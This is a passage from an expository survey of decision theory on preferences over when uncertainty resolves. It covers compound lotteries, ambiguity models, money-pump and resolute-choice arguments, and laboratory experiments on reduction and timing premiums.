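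A small example shows the difference between the maxmin and variational models. A bet gives a utility of 100 or 0, and the discount factor β is 0.8. The person thinks the chance of winning is 0.5 but worries that it may be 0.3. In the maxmin model, she uses 0.3 to value the bet. With a late draw, the bet is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24. An early draw gives her 80 or 0, which is also worth 0.3 × 80 = 24.

In the variational model, suppose the probability of 0.3 carries a penalty of 10. With a late draw, she takes the lower of 50 and 30 + 10, which is 40, or 32 after discounting. With an early draw, she takes the lower of 40 and 24 + 10, which is 34, so she prefers the early draw. When the draw is early, discounting shrinks the stakes but not the penalty, so the pessimistic case lowers her value by less.

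In the two models with φ, the person always likes the earlier draw at least as much as the later one if the curvature −φ″/φ′ does not vary too much. When utility can take any real value, this means the curvature stays between βA and A for some constant A, a range of only about 5% if β is 0.95. In second-order expected utility this condition is also necessary, so if the curvature varies more, she sometimes prefers the later draw.

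The stronger monotonicity axiom of Marinacci and colleagues rules out some of these possibilities. They prove that a person with recursive preferences who satisfies it and is averse to uncertainty must have variational preferences. Strzalecki's result then implies that she can never strictly prefer the later draw.

Under maxmin expected utility, unlike the Epstein–Zin formula, a person can treat variation across states differently from variation over time and still be indifferent to when uncertainty resolves. In the other models of ambiguity aversion, changing the degree of ambiguity aversion generally changes the attitude to timing as well. Second-order expected utility is an extreme case because it can be rewritten as Kreps–Porteus preferences, so the same choices fit both a person who dislikes ambiguity and a person who likes early news. Strzalecki warns that if an asset-pricing model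 built on such preferences succeeds, the reason may be either ambiguity aversion or a preference for early news.

### The role of domain and smoothness

Strzalecki's result may seem to contradict Chew and Epstein's. If a person applies rank-dependent utility to bets on events and distorts probabilities in a suitably pessimistic way, her rule is a special case of maxmin expected utility, so she is indifferent to timing. But if she applies the same rule to lotteries, she cares when she learns which of two equally good tickets she holds.

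Strzalecki explains that lotteries and bets on events allow different comparisons. With lotteries, any probability mixture can happen early or late, including a toss between two risky tickets. With bets on events, he compares a bet on tomorrow's urn with the same bet on the next day's urn, and each bet resolves all at once. Indifference in his sense is therefore closer to time neutrality than to reduction, and it does not settle how a person feels about partial news. A person may also treat known and unknown odds differently. When Strzalecki extends his model to include draws with known odds, a person with any of the preferences in his table is indifferent to the timing of those draws, even if she wants to see inside an unknown urn as soon as possible.

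The restriction to one stage also depends on technical assumptions. In their 1996 version, Grant and colleagues prove it for smooth preferences, so the result does not cover disappointment aversion, whose formula has a kink. They add that it does not extend to quadratic utility, which values a lottery by averaging a function of two prizes over all pairs of prizes. Someone with smooth recursive preferences based on quadratic utility can like information and still depart from the Kreps–Porteus form at more than one stage. The four-step argument for a single rule does not assume smoothness, but it does assume that all consumption comes at the end. If the person also consumes between the draws, using the same rule at each stage no longer makes early and late resolution equally good, as Epstein–Zin preferences show.

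Dillenberger finds that, under Segal's axioms, a person with quadratic utility who always prefers one-shot resolution of uncertainty must follow expected utility.

All the results for known odds also assume either conditional independence or consistency, its counterpart across dates, so they do not apply to someone who keeps reduction instead.

These theorems determine the direction of a timing preference but not its size. In the variational example, the earlier draw was worth 34 and the later one 32. If the penalty on the pessimistic probability falls from 10 to 1, the values become 25 and 24.8. The person still prefers the earlier draw, but by only 0.2 instead of 2.

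## Is it irrational to violate conditional independence?

The usual objection to violating conditional independence is that it costs money. In the running example, the person who keeps reduction and uses the disappointment rule with β = 1 prefers A to B outright but B to A on the branch, because D′ is worth 444 to her and C′ only 429. So she plans to take B, but if she wins the draw and thinks afresh, she wants A.

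Suppose she starts with C′ and a dealer offers her two trades.

1. Before the first draw, he offers to replace A with B on the branch for a fee of 10. She accepts, because D′ minus the fee is worth 434.
2. If she wins the first draw, he offers to change B back into A for another 300. She accepts again, because 2,700 is more than the 2,667 that B is worth to her.

She now has the lottery she started with, but she is 10 poorer if she loses the first draw and 310 poorer if she wins it.

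Faria (2016) points out in *Time, Hope, and Independence* that this kind of exploitation only works on someone who doesn't foresee her change of mind. If she does foresee it, she refuses the first trade. But she would pay up to about 16 to choose between A and B without hearing the result of the first draw, since she would then choose D, worth 444, instead of ending up with C′. Critics consider this irrational too, because she is paying to avoid free information.

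Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* presents a problem that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa based on one by Maurice Allais. A person has an 11% chance of getting to choose between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The remaining 89% pays $1 million in the first version of the problem and nothing in the second. When people see only the overall odds of each prize, most prefer the sure million in the first version and the gamble in the second. Yet anyone who gets to choose has the same two options in both versions.

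### Three premises

Faria sets out the argument with three conditions from the philosopher Edward McClennen:

- Dynamic consistency: when the person reaches a later choice, she accepts the same options that she accepted when planning.
- Separability: at each choice, she decides as she would if the problem began there.
- Plan reduction: she ranks plans only by the final odds of each prize, whatever the order of the draws and choices.

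Suppose she prefers A to B. By separability, she still prefers A after winning the first draw. By dynamic consistency, she must plan to take A, so she ranks C′ above D′. By plan reduction, she ranks C above D. The same steps work for any two tickets and any other branches, so the three premises imply the ordinary independence axiom. With the usual assumptions about continuity and ordering, they also imply expected utility.

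The first two premises alone imply conditional independence. Plan reduction lets critics infer that someone who chooses A and D ranks D′ above C′.

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, derive independence from similar premises for compound lotteries in which no time passes between the draws. Their premises are dynamic consistency, reduction, and consequentialism, which takes the place of separability by making unrealised branches irrelevant. McClennen shows that none of his three conditions follows from the other two, so anyone who calls the choice of A and D irrational has to defend all three.

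### Risks that did not happen

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability. If a person cares about the lottery as a whole, he argues, a risk she has already borne can still affect what she wants, just as yesterday's dinner can affect what she wants today. When she reaches a branch that had probability λ, she should prefer p to q exactly when

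λT(p) + (1 − λ)R ≻ λT(q) + (1 − λ)R,

where R holds the branches that didn't happen. Her later preferences then agree with her plan by construction. In the running example, she still wants B after winning the first draw, so the dealer can't sell her the second trade.

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin argues that since his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, she should toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

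The mother seems sensible, but her reason is fairness, which depends on how the children got what they got. It is less obvious why having escaped a 75% chance of nothing should make someone prefer a gamble for 4,000 to a sure 3,000.

Machina's rule also makes good advice depend on a person's history. Suppose two people with the same disappointment rule are choosing between A and B. One reached this choice by winning a draw with a 0.25 chance, the other by winning one with a 0.6 chance, and both would otherwise have received nothing. Under the rule, the first should take B and the second A. An adviser would have to ask what risks each had run, and the right advice could depend on how far back the adviser looked.

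### Keeping to the plan

McClennen also rejects separability, but he appeals to a person's resolve instead of a change in her preferences. His resolute chooser decides at the start which plan is best and treats that judgement as settling her later choices. She takes B because she planned to, even if she would now choose A if this were her only choice. Machina's chooser behaves the same way, but she prefers B by then.

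Lotito illustrates resolute choice with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would like to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop, but he knows that by then he will be addicted and want to continue. A resolute person takes the drug and stops in time, and if he can do this, he gets the outcome he likes best.

The woman with the lottery has no addiction to overcome, but sticking to her plan means turning down A when, considered afresh, it is worth 333 more to her than B. She can say that sticking to plans was better for her as judged from the start, since it gives her a lottery worth 444 instead of 429. A critic will answer that the first draw is over and she should choose what is best now.

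In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility by showing how someone who violates it could be led into a loss. He includes a chapter against resolute choice, which would otherwise let such a person avoid the loss.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) challenges the claim that such people do badly by their own standards. If a person values certainty for its own sake, a critic can't show that her choices are irrational just by pointing to what she loses. If she values certainty only for the outcomes it leads to, she can avoid those choices without giving up her preferences. The first part of this reply is hardest to accept in the case of the dealer's two trades, which leave her with the lottery she started with and less money.

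### Denying that only the final odds matter

Kreps, Porteus, Segal and Dillenberger keep the first two premises and reject reduction. A person who values lotteries stage by stage plans by working back from her later choices, so, as Faria notes, she has no reason to depart from her plan. If she applies the double-weight rule at each stage, she plans to take A on the branch and still wants A when she gets there, so the dealer can't sell her the first trade.

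She may still pay to avoid information. If she chooses between A and B after hearing the result of the first draw, she will take A, and if she chooses without hearing it, she will in effect take D. She would therefore pay up to about 16 not to hear it, the same amount as the person who keeps reduction and foresees her own change of mind. She would pay because she dislikes partial news, whereas the other person would pay because she doesn't trust herself to keep to her plan.

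The recursive person and the person who keeps reduction behave differently when no choice is left to make. Suppose each holds D′, with B already fixed on the branch. The recursive person values D′ at 381 and would pay up to about 63 to have all the uncertainty resolved in one draw, while the person who keeps reduction would pay nothing. A critic who thinks it irrational to pay to avoid useless news should therefore object to the recursive person at least as much as to the person who keeps reduction.

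Faria doesn't think rationality requires someone deciding for herself over time to satisfy reduction. She may enjoy gambling or want to keep her hopes alive, and standard decision theory doesn't usually restrict what people can enjoy. But Faria would still require reduction of those who decide on behalf of others, such as social planners, because their own taste for suspense should not affect the people they decide for.

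This defence depends on the wait between the draws. Karni and Schmeidler's setting has no wait, so hope and worry have no time to develop. A person may still enjoy taking part in several draws, or find it hard to multiply the odds. But difficulty with arithmetic only explains why she treats D′ and D differently, without giving her a good reason to do so.

### What news does she expect?

*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) concerns choices where the odds are unknown. Hill accepts that a person's plans should agree with her later preferences and that unrealised branches are irrelevant. But he argues that economists have formalised the first requirement wrongly, because they test her plans against news she may not expect.

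In his example, a drug company is testing its only product. An investor knows that the chance of a regular result is one third, but she doesn't know how the remaining two thirds divides between good and bad. She considers four bets, each paying $10 million if it wins.

| Bet | Wins if the result is |
|---|---|
| f₁ | Regular or bad |
| g₁ | Good or bad |
| f₂ | Regular |
| g₂ | Good |

She prefers g₁ to f₁ and f₂ to g₂, because she knows the odds of g₁ and f₂. The standard objection is that she can't keep both preferences once she learns part of the result. Suppose she will learn only whether the result is bad. If she learns that it isn't, f₁ and f₂ become the same bet, and so do g₁ and g₂. She must then rank f₁ against g₁ the same way she ranks f₂ against g₂, which contradicts at least one of her original preferences.

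Hill replies that she may not expect exactly this news. The company might say nothing, for example. In his example, she would prefer f₁ after hearing that the result isn't bad, but g₁ if she hears nothing. Consistency restricts her choice today only if one bet is at least as good in every situation she expects to face. Neither bet meets that condition here, so she can prefer g₁ today without contradicting her plans.

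She might instead know that the company will report only whether the result is bad. Hill proves that, in this case, her beliefs must be rectangular if she is consistent and uses the maxmin rule. This means they combine a set of probabilities for the possible reports with a separate set for what remains uncertain after each report. Rectangular beliefs cannot produce her original pair of preferences, so if she has those preferences and is consistent, she must be expecting some other news.

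This reply works well when nobody has told the investor what she will learn. It helps much less in the running example, where the person knows the odds and exactly what the first draw will reveal. If she accepts that description and ignores the past, consistency requires her to rank C′ above D′. Hill's argument therefore makes aversion to unknown odds easier to defend, but someone who prefers D′ to C′ needs a different defence.

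### Consistency without avoiding information

People who violate conditional independence don't have to avoid information. Suppose a person satisfies reduction and carries out her plans, as Machina and McClennen recommend. If she gets extra news, she can still follow any plan she could have followed without it, with the same final odds, so the news can't hurt her and may let her make a better plan. The person who paid 16 to avoid learning the result of the first draw paid because she expected to abandon her plan.

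Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000), in *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a dynamically consistent person to always prefer more informative signals. These conditions do not imply recursivity, reduction or independence, so none of the three is necessary for this preference.

We can easily construct a person who violates all three. She starts with the disappointment value of the final odds at β = 1, then adds a bonus for each ticket she might hold after the first stage. Each bonus is the square of the ticket's average prize divided by 100,000, weighted by her chance of holding that ticket.

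| Lottery | Disappointment value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 90 | 3,090 |
| B | 2,667 | 102 | 2,769 |
| C | 429 | 6 | 434 |
| D | 444 | 6 | 451 |
| C′ | 429 | 23 | 451 |
| D′ | 444 | 26 | 470 |

She prefers A to B but D′ to C′, so she violates conditional independence. She values D′ more than D, so she violates reduction. She also violates independence at the second stage, since she prefers D to C.

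Extra news can never make her worse off if she sticks to her plan. It doesn't change the final odds, so the first part of the value stays the same, and it spreads out the averages of the tickets she might hold, which can only raise the average of their squares. If the news also helps her find a better plan, she gains even more.

Hill reaches a related conclusion for cases where the odds are unknown. In his account, a consistent person turns down news only if accepting it would compromise other information she expected to receive, so the news isn't free.

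### A patient who wants to know what to prepare for

Pope and Selten make the opposite complaint. They think the Kreps–Porteus theory keeps too much independence and so leaves out what people know and feel while they wait.

In their example, a patient has a rare nerve disease. In 50 months, he has a 45% chance of going blind, a 45% chance of completely losing his sense of balance and a 10% chance of escaping both. He will find out which after 46 months. A painless, free treatment would remove the danger to his balance but raise the chance of blindness to 90%.

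Suppose he would slightly prefer a 90% chance of losing his balance to a 90% chance of blindness, although no treatment offers him the first option. His current prospect is an even mixture of these two lotteries, so the substitution axiom requires him to prefer it to the treatment. But he might reasonably take the treatment so that he knows what to prepare for. He could learn Braille and come to terms with his likely future, instead of worrying about two different disasters.

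His choice violates independence at the second stage but not conditional independence. Suppose a test could tell him today which of the two conditions to fear, leaving him with a 90% chance of that one. By conditional independence, he would find the test at least as good as the treatment, because one result would give him the same odds as the treatment and the other would give him odds he likes slightly better. He would therefore prefer the test to waiting in ignorance, for the same reasons he takes the treatment. His preferences do violate betweenness, since he ranks the mixture below both of its parts. Disappointment aversion can't explain his choice either.

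Pope and Selten also object to the axiom's interpretation. If the weights in a mixture are probabilities, they argue, an earlier draw must decide which lottery the patient gets, yet the axiom gives only one resolution date. But the draws can all take place on that date. A doctor could spin one wheel to choose between two others and immediately spin the chosen one, telling the patient nothing until the end. The weights are then ordinary probabilities. The example is still persuasive, because the patient has to live with the mixture until that date.

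The best answer is that he also has to decide whether to learn Braille, although Pope and Selten stipulate that he has no choices apart from the treatment. Suppose escaping both conditions has a utility of 100. Blindness has a utility of 30 if he has prepared for it, loss of balance has a utility of 32 if he has prepared for that, and either condition has a utility of zero if he hasn't prepared for it. He can prepare for only one.

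- With a 90% chance of losing his balance, he prepares for that, and his expected utility is 38.8.
- With the treatment, he prepares for blindness, and his expected utility is 37.
- With neither, he prepares for loss of balance, and his expected utility is 24.4.

This gives the ranking that Pope and Selten describe, and he has maximised expected utility throughout. The substitution axiom fails when we consider only his health outcomes, but holds once we include how he prepares. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, also allow for such preferences, but with a theory of changing tastes that keeps a form of time consistency. Their theory reduces to that of Kreps and Porteus when tastes do not change.

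This answer doesn't cover the patient's worry, which he may feel even if he has nothing to prepare. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy include feelings in the outcomes. In their two-period model, a person's emotional state in the first period depends partly on the odds of his emotional states in the second, and he maximises expected utility over his emotional states in both periods. The patient can then choose the treatment because he will be calmer while he waits.

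Faria thinks that some feelings don't belong in the outcomes. Hope, for example, arises from all the possible results together and is not a property of any one. The same is true of the patient's distress at not knowing which disaster to expect. We can still include this distress in the description of each outcome, but then the axiom becomes hard to test, as with the student's month of worry in France.

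## What experiments show about compound lotteries and timing

Experimenters can find out which axioms people break, whether or not breaking them is irrational. Someone who chooses A over B and D over C violates either conditional independence or reduction, and her choice between the staged lotteries C′ and D′ shows which.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 141 people that choice in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They described a game that ends without a prize 75% of the time and otherwise leads to a second stage, where the player gets A or B. The respondents had to choose before the game began, and no money was at stake. Seventy-eight percent chose A, which amounts to choosing C′ over D′. In the one-stage versions, 80% chose A over B, but only 35% chose C over D.

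If the groups were alike, at least 43% of people would choose C′ over D′ but D over C. These choices would violate reduction, because each staged lottery has the same final odds as its one-stage version. The evidence against conditional independence is weaker, since the figures are compatible with as few as 2% of people violating it. They are also compatible with 42%, because different people answered each question and switches in opposite directions would cancel out.

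Kahneman and Tversky concluded that respondents ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options. If so, respondents satisfied conditional independence by simplifying the problem, and we can't infer from their answers how they would feel while waiting for a second draw.

Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reached a different result in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998), where each subject faced a single problem for real money. They broke the move from the first pair of options to the second into steps and gave each version to a separate group. People who had to commit before the first draw chose significantly differently from people who chose after surviving it. If those who survive the draw choose as they would between A and B outright, then people rank the two tickets differently on their own than on a branch, which counts against conditional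 independence.

### Prices for bets with the same odds

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) asked people to price bets that differed only in their stages. Each subject bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns, which each held ten balls that could be red or black.

- Urn 1 held five red balls and five black ones.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- For urn 3, a random draw from the numbers 0 to 10 determined how many balls were red.
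- For urn 4, a random draw made all the balls red or all of them black.

A bet on urn 1 resolves late, a bet on urn 4 resolves early, and a bet on urn 3 resolves gradually. A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars. Before any draws, each subject named the lowest price at which she would sell each bet. The computer then made a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was higher than her price. This version had 104 subjects, and another 38 took part in a version with prizes of $20.

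The table gives the prices that three of the rules from earlier sections predict for the $2 bets. The Kreps–Porteus example uses square-root utility for early risks and linear utility for late ones, so a person with these preferences likes late resolution best.

| Bet | Expected utility, linear | Disappointment rule, β = 1 | Kreps–Porteus example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 (late) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
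| Urn 3 (gradual) | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Urn 4 (early) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Only 23 of the 142 subjects gave urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price, as reduction requires. Halevy found two main patterns among the others, about equally common. One group priced the bets as in the disappointment column, with urn 3 below the other two. The other group ranked urn 1 first, urn 3 second and urn 4 last, as in the Kreps–Porteus column.

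Little time passed between the draws, so the second group can't have been paying to stay hopeful for weeks. Halevy suggests that they may have followed a habit from everyday life, where risks often come in bundles. Someone who bet many times on urn 4 would win every time or never, whereas on urn 1 her wins and losses would tend to offset. People who dislike large swings in their total winnings might therefore prefer urn 1, even when they bet only once.

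These prices are evidence against reduction, but they don't test conditional independence, because no participant ranked the same two tickets both on their own and as branches of a compound lottery. The first pattern is consistent with Segal's recursion, but also with people reacting to changes in their expectations and violating conditional independence.

Economists have also criticised this way of eliciting prices because a person who violates independence may have reason to misstate her true price. Halevy replies that someone who accepts reduction would see urns 1, 3 and 4 as the same bet, and so would name the same price for all three, even if that price was not her true one.

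### Higher odds, larger discounts

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) varied the odds of winning in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*. In their first study, 94 students in Paris compared bets to win €50 with sure amounts. In the gradual version, a first draw took two balls from an urn to fill a second urn, and a draw from the second urn decided the bet. The table gives the average certainty equivalents in euros.

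| Chance of winning | Simple bet | All settled by the first draw | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 9.91 | 9.85 | 9.25 |
| 1/2 | 22.65 | 22.17 | 20.72 |
| 11/12 | 37.74 | 36.30 | 34.72 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues reject reduction, because participants' certainty equivalents differed between bets with the same odds. They do not reject the hypothesis that participants are time neutral on average. On both points, participants as a group behaved as Segal and Dillenberger assume.

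The gradual bet at even odds is harder for Dillenberger's theory to explain. The second urn holds one winning and one losing ball, or two of a kind, which are equally likely to be winning or losing. If it holds one of each, the subject has an ordinary even chance, which she can replace with its certainty equivalent. If it holds two of a kind, the first draw has already settled an even chance, which under time neutrality is as good as one settled later. The whole bet is therefore a mixture of an even chance and its own certainty equivalent. Negative certainty independence requires such a mixture to be exactly as good as its parts, so the theory predicts no discount, but the average discount was €1.93.

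About half of the subjects were advanced engineering students at an elite school, and their average discount on this bet was €0.29, compared with €3.72 for students from other fields. This suggests that some subjects marked the bet down because they found it hard to evaluate, not because they disliked partial news.

The discount on compound bets also grew with the chance of winning. This trend was significant only among subjects who saw the compound bets first, although it reappeared when Abdellaoui and colleagues compared only the type of bet each person saw first. They suggest that people respond less to changes in the odds when a bet is compound. They cite an experiment by Friedman in which people tended to value compound bets above simple ones when the chance of winning was between about 6% and 56%. A person with a preference for one-shot resolution would never do this.

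### How much of this is arithmetic?

In a second study of 115 students, engineers followed reduction about as often as the others. All the bets with known odds gave an even chance of winning, and 11 of the 75 engineers and 6 of the 40 other students, about 15% of each group, gave the simple bet and three compound bets the same value. If people broke reduction only because they couldn't multiply the odds, the engineers' mathematical training should have helped.

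But a strict test counts small slips as violations. The students valued four bets to the nearest euro, and a one-euro difference among those values was enough to fail. Some of the 98 who failed may have accepted reduction in principle but answered carelessly. The average discount in the first study is better evidence of a systematic dislike of compound lotteries, and it was small among the engineers.

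*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most subjects, both students and policy makers, reduce compound lotteries when the probabilities are simple enough. Difficulty therefore affects whether people reduce them, even if training in mathematics doesn't remove that difficulty. A person who misjudges a complicated lottery may still agree that only the final odds should count.

The two pricing experiments also differ on how reduction relates to attitudes toward unknown odds. In Segal's model, a person who accepts reduction should not mind unknown odds. In Halevy's data, 22 of the 23 people who satisfied reduction priced urns 1 and 2 the same. *Uncertainty and Compound Lotteries* (Halevy and Ozdenoren, 2022) cites several replications of this link, including one with a representative US sample. In the second Paris study, 4 of the 17 people who satisfied reduction still disliked unknown odds,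 and all four were engineers. More than half of those who didn't mind unknown odds violated reduction.

The way experimenters pay their subjects raises a further problem. In Paris, each subject answered many questions, and a random draw then picked one of her answers to be played for money. This made the whole session a compound lottery with one question on each branch. A subject who satisfies conditional independence can answer each question as if it were the only one, but someone who violates it might answer differently because of what is on the other branches. So Abdellaoui and colleagues had to rely on something like conditional independence to test reduction. They describe the evidence that people answer each question separately as mixed but generally supportive. Halevy avoided randomly choosing a question by paying for all four bets, and Cubitt and his co-authors avoided it by giving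 each person a single task.

### An undrawn lottery or an undisclosed fact

Other experiments test when people want to learn a result that they can't do anything about. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) described the same uncertainty in two ways. People preferred to delay the resolution when she presented it as a compound lottery, but preferred to learn the outcome sooner when she presented it as information. Both groups were willing to pay for the timing they preferred.

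The theories in the earlier sections treat the two descriptions as the same two-stage lottery, so no single ranking of such lotteries can produce both results. Dropping reduction or conditional independence doesn't help, because the two descriptions give the same odds at each stage.

In the first of the three experiments in *Timing and Skewness of Information Revelation*, the difference in timing preferences does not depend on whether the outcome has already been determined. This rules out one possible explanation for the difference, that people are curious about facts that already exist but not about a coin that is still to be tossed. In a second experiment, the description also affects whether people prefer news that might greatly raise their chances or news that might greatly lower them.

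How people prefer uncertainty to resolve also depends on whether they are uncertain about a value or a probability. In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024), most subjects chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once, for both gains and losses. Kreps–Porteus preferences do not distinguish the two cases. The paper's explanation is that people get utility from the process of taking in information.

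An experimenter measuring attitudes to timing therefore has to choose how to describe the lotteries, and that choice can reverse the result. Estimates from an experiment with lotteries may not apply to medical tests, where the patient's condition is already determined and the doctor controls only when the patient learns of it.

### Good news in pieces, bad news at once

Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond found in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* (2023) that people generally preferred positively skewed news. News is positively skewed if it might make a person certain of winning but will more often lower her chances a little, like the "bad news in pieces" in the earlier examples. "Good news in pieces" is negatively skewed.

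In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) compared each kind of gradual news with immediate news. They showed 125 students at the University of Maryland three closed boxes on a screen. Each student picked a box and would win $10 if it contained a prize. In four separate problems, the student then chose how the experimenters should reveal the contents.

In two of the problems, the boxes opened one at a time, a minute apart. A student who chose "early" saw her own box open first and learned the result at once. If she chose "late", the other two boxes opened first. With one prize, her chance rose from a third to a half if the first box was empty, and she had lost if it held the prize. With two prizes, her chance fell from two thirds to a half if the first box held a prize, and she had won if it was empty. In the other two problems, all three boxes opened together,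 either immediately or after two minutes.

| Problem | Strict preferences | Share of these choosing early |
|---|---|---|
| One prize, boxes open one at a time | 102 | 39% |
| Two prizes, boxes open one at a time | 95 | 59% |
| One prize, boxes open together | 93 | 66% |
| Two prizes, boxes open together | 92 | 65% |

Most students wanted early news in every problem except the first, where waiting meant that good news would come gradually and bad news all at once. To measure how much they cared, Gul and colleagues offered them between 1 and 50 cents to switch. Only 16% of students would switch for one cent in all four problems, and in each problem about a third refused even 50 cents.

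Under Kreps–Porteus preferences, a student must make the same choice in the first two problems. Whether there is one prize or two, the options differ only in whether she learns the result of a 50–50 gamble early or late, on a branch she reaches with probability two thirds. Because she satisfies independence at the first stage, the other branch cannot affect her choice. Dillenberger's theory also implies that she does not prefer gradual news in either problem.

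The peak-trough model allows the two answers to differ because waiting improves the expected peak when there is one prize and worsens the expected trough when there are two. In the model's simplest version, a student who makes the majority choice in both problems must have positive weights H and L, so she must prefer good news in pieces to bad news in pieces when her chances start even. Masatlioglu and his co-authors found the opposite. The simplest version also implies indifference when all the boxes open together. The full model adds a curve that allows for a general preference for early or late news. It can fit more of these results but has more parameters.

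### More people care about stages than about dates

Zarate-Pina (2021), in *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, used one experiment to measure attitudes to when uncertainty resolves and to whether it resolves in stages. The participants were 121 students in London, who took part online for prizes of £15, half with known odds and half with unknown odds. The early draw came right after they made their choices, and the late draw came 30 minutes later. In the gradual lotteries, an early draw changed a person's chances and a late draw settled the result.

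One gradual lottery began with a 50% chance of winning. The first draw had a 20% chance of raising this to 75%, and otherwise lowered it to about 44%. Zarate-Pina calculated these figures and showed them to subjects on the screen, so those who disliked the lottery were not simply failing to work out the odds.

About 70% to 85% of subjects chose early over late resolution, but most of them did not care much. Subjects counted as having a strict preference only if they kept to their choice when the other option paid 50 pence more. By this measure, 11% to 27% had a strict preference between early and late resolution, depending on the lottery. When one of the options was gradual resolution, 32% to 61% had a strict preference.

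This pattern partly supports Dillenberger's decision to assume time neutrality and study gradual resolution separately, but it doesn't support his assumption that people who care about stages all prefer one-shot resolution. Zarate-Pina describes subjects as quite evenly split between one-shot and gradual resolution when the odds are known, although the paper's abstract reports that a majority strictly preferred not to get news gradually. Nielsen also found no evidence of a general aversion to gradual resolution.

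About a quarter of the subjects with known odds switched to gradual news for at least one kind of lottery when the alternative was hearing everything late. These subjects ranked early resolution first, gradual resolution second and late resolution last. Kreps–Porteus preferences with a convex f give this ranking, but the disappointment rule with a positive β does not.

When the odds were unknown, people's choices depended on their approximate chance of winning. About a third chose early over gradual resolution when their chance was roughly 10%, compared with 80% when it was roughly 90%. Zarate-Pina argues that, in this design, a person with maxmin preferences should always avoid gradual news. Only 3 of the 61 subjects with unknown odds did so. The difference between low and high chances was also unrelated to whether a subject disliked unknown odds in a separate test, so ambiguity aversion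 does not seem to explain it.

### What people will pay to know five weeks early

Subjects in most of these experiments earn money, and early news about money helps people plan their spending. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, therefore had people consume in the laboratory. Their 61 subjects, mostly students in Berlin, came in three times, with the second visit a week after the first and the third four weeks after the second. At each of the last two visits, subjects spent 90 minutes partly watching YouTube and partly moving sliders on a screen, a task Meissner and Pfeiffer chose because it was dull.

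At the first visit, the subjects chose between options like these:

- They get 50 minutes of YouTube at the second visit, and a coin tossed today determines whether they get 85 or 5 minutes at the third.
- They get a different amount of YouTube at the second visit, and a coin tossed at the third visit determines whether they get 85 or 5 minutes there.

A subject's timing premium is the share of expected consumption she would give up for the early toss, measured from the amount in the second option at which she switches. The average premium was 4.5%, or a little over four minutes of YouTube. Most people were close to indifferent, and 59% had a premium below 2%. About 15% had premiums above 10%, and two people would have given up more than a third of their viewing time. Nobody had a strong preference for the late toss.

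Because every visit lasted 90 minutes, knowing the result of the toss did little to help subjects plan their time outside the experiment. Meissner and Pfeiffer acknowledge that some subjects may still have found it useful to know how long they would be watching, in which case the true premium is even lower. The average is far below the premiums that some well-known asset-pricing models imply.

They also tested whether the Epstein–Zin parameters r and s predict a person's timing premium. They estimated both parameters from 42 other choices that didn't involve the timing of news. For the group as a whole, both were about 0.71, so the formula predicts indifference to timing.

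The formula predicted positive premiums for some people and negative premiums for others, but it did not predict the premiums they revealed. According to the theory, a person whose predicted premium was ten points higher should also have had a measured premium ten points higher. The estimated measured premium was instead about two points lower, a difference not significantly different from zero. Risk aversion, patience and willingness to shift consumption between dates also did not explain the premiums when Meissner and Pfeiffer entered them separately.

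Errors in measuring r and s could hide a real link, since each person's estimates rest on a few dozen choices. Such errors are a less convincing explanation for the results in the published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), which reports an average premium of around 5% and a negative correlation between predicted and measured premiums. Noise alone would tend to move the correlation towards zero.

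According to Kubler and colleagues, roughly 40% of the subjects in the published version were indifferent to timing. They cite this result in support of Selden and Stux's model, which makes everyone indifferent. The result is better evidence against the Epstein–Zin link than for universal indifference, because the other 60% or so were not indifferent. An economist could use it to justify a model that includes indifferent people, but would still need to explain the minority who would pay a lot.

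### Which theories fit the same people?

Gul and colleagues report how often each combination of four answers occurred in the box experiment, which helps in comparing theories. The table shows how many students gave answers compatible with each theory. A student counts as indifferent if she would switch for one cent.

| Theory | Prediction | Students who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, or any other theory that keeps reduction | Indifferent in all four problems | 16% |
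| Dillenberger's one-shot resolution | Indifferent when the boxes open together; never prefers late when they open one at a time | 16% |
| Hidden plans | Never prefers late | 36% |
| Kreps–Porteus preferences | Same answer in both problems where the boxes open one at a time | 66% |

The 16% in the first two rows are the same people, so Dillenberger's theory fits no more students than expected utility does. It fails mainly because few students were indifferent when all the boxes opened together. The theory did better in Halevy's experiment, but his subjects put prices on bets and did not choose when to hear the result, so they may not have thought about waiting.

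Kreps–Porteus preferences fit the answers best, partly because they rule out so little. With a suitable f, they allow any answers when the boxes open together. They cannot explain the answers of the 21% of students who chose late with one prize and early with two, or the 6% who did the reverse. The majority choice reversed because the first group was larger than the second, so the majority choices violate the theory even though most students gave answers that it allows.

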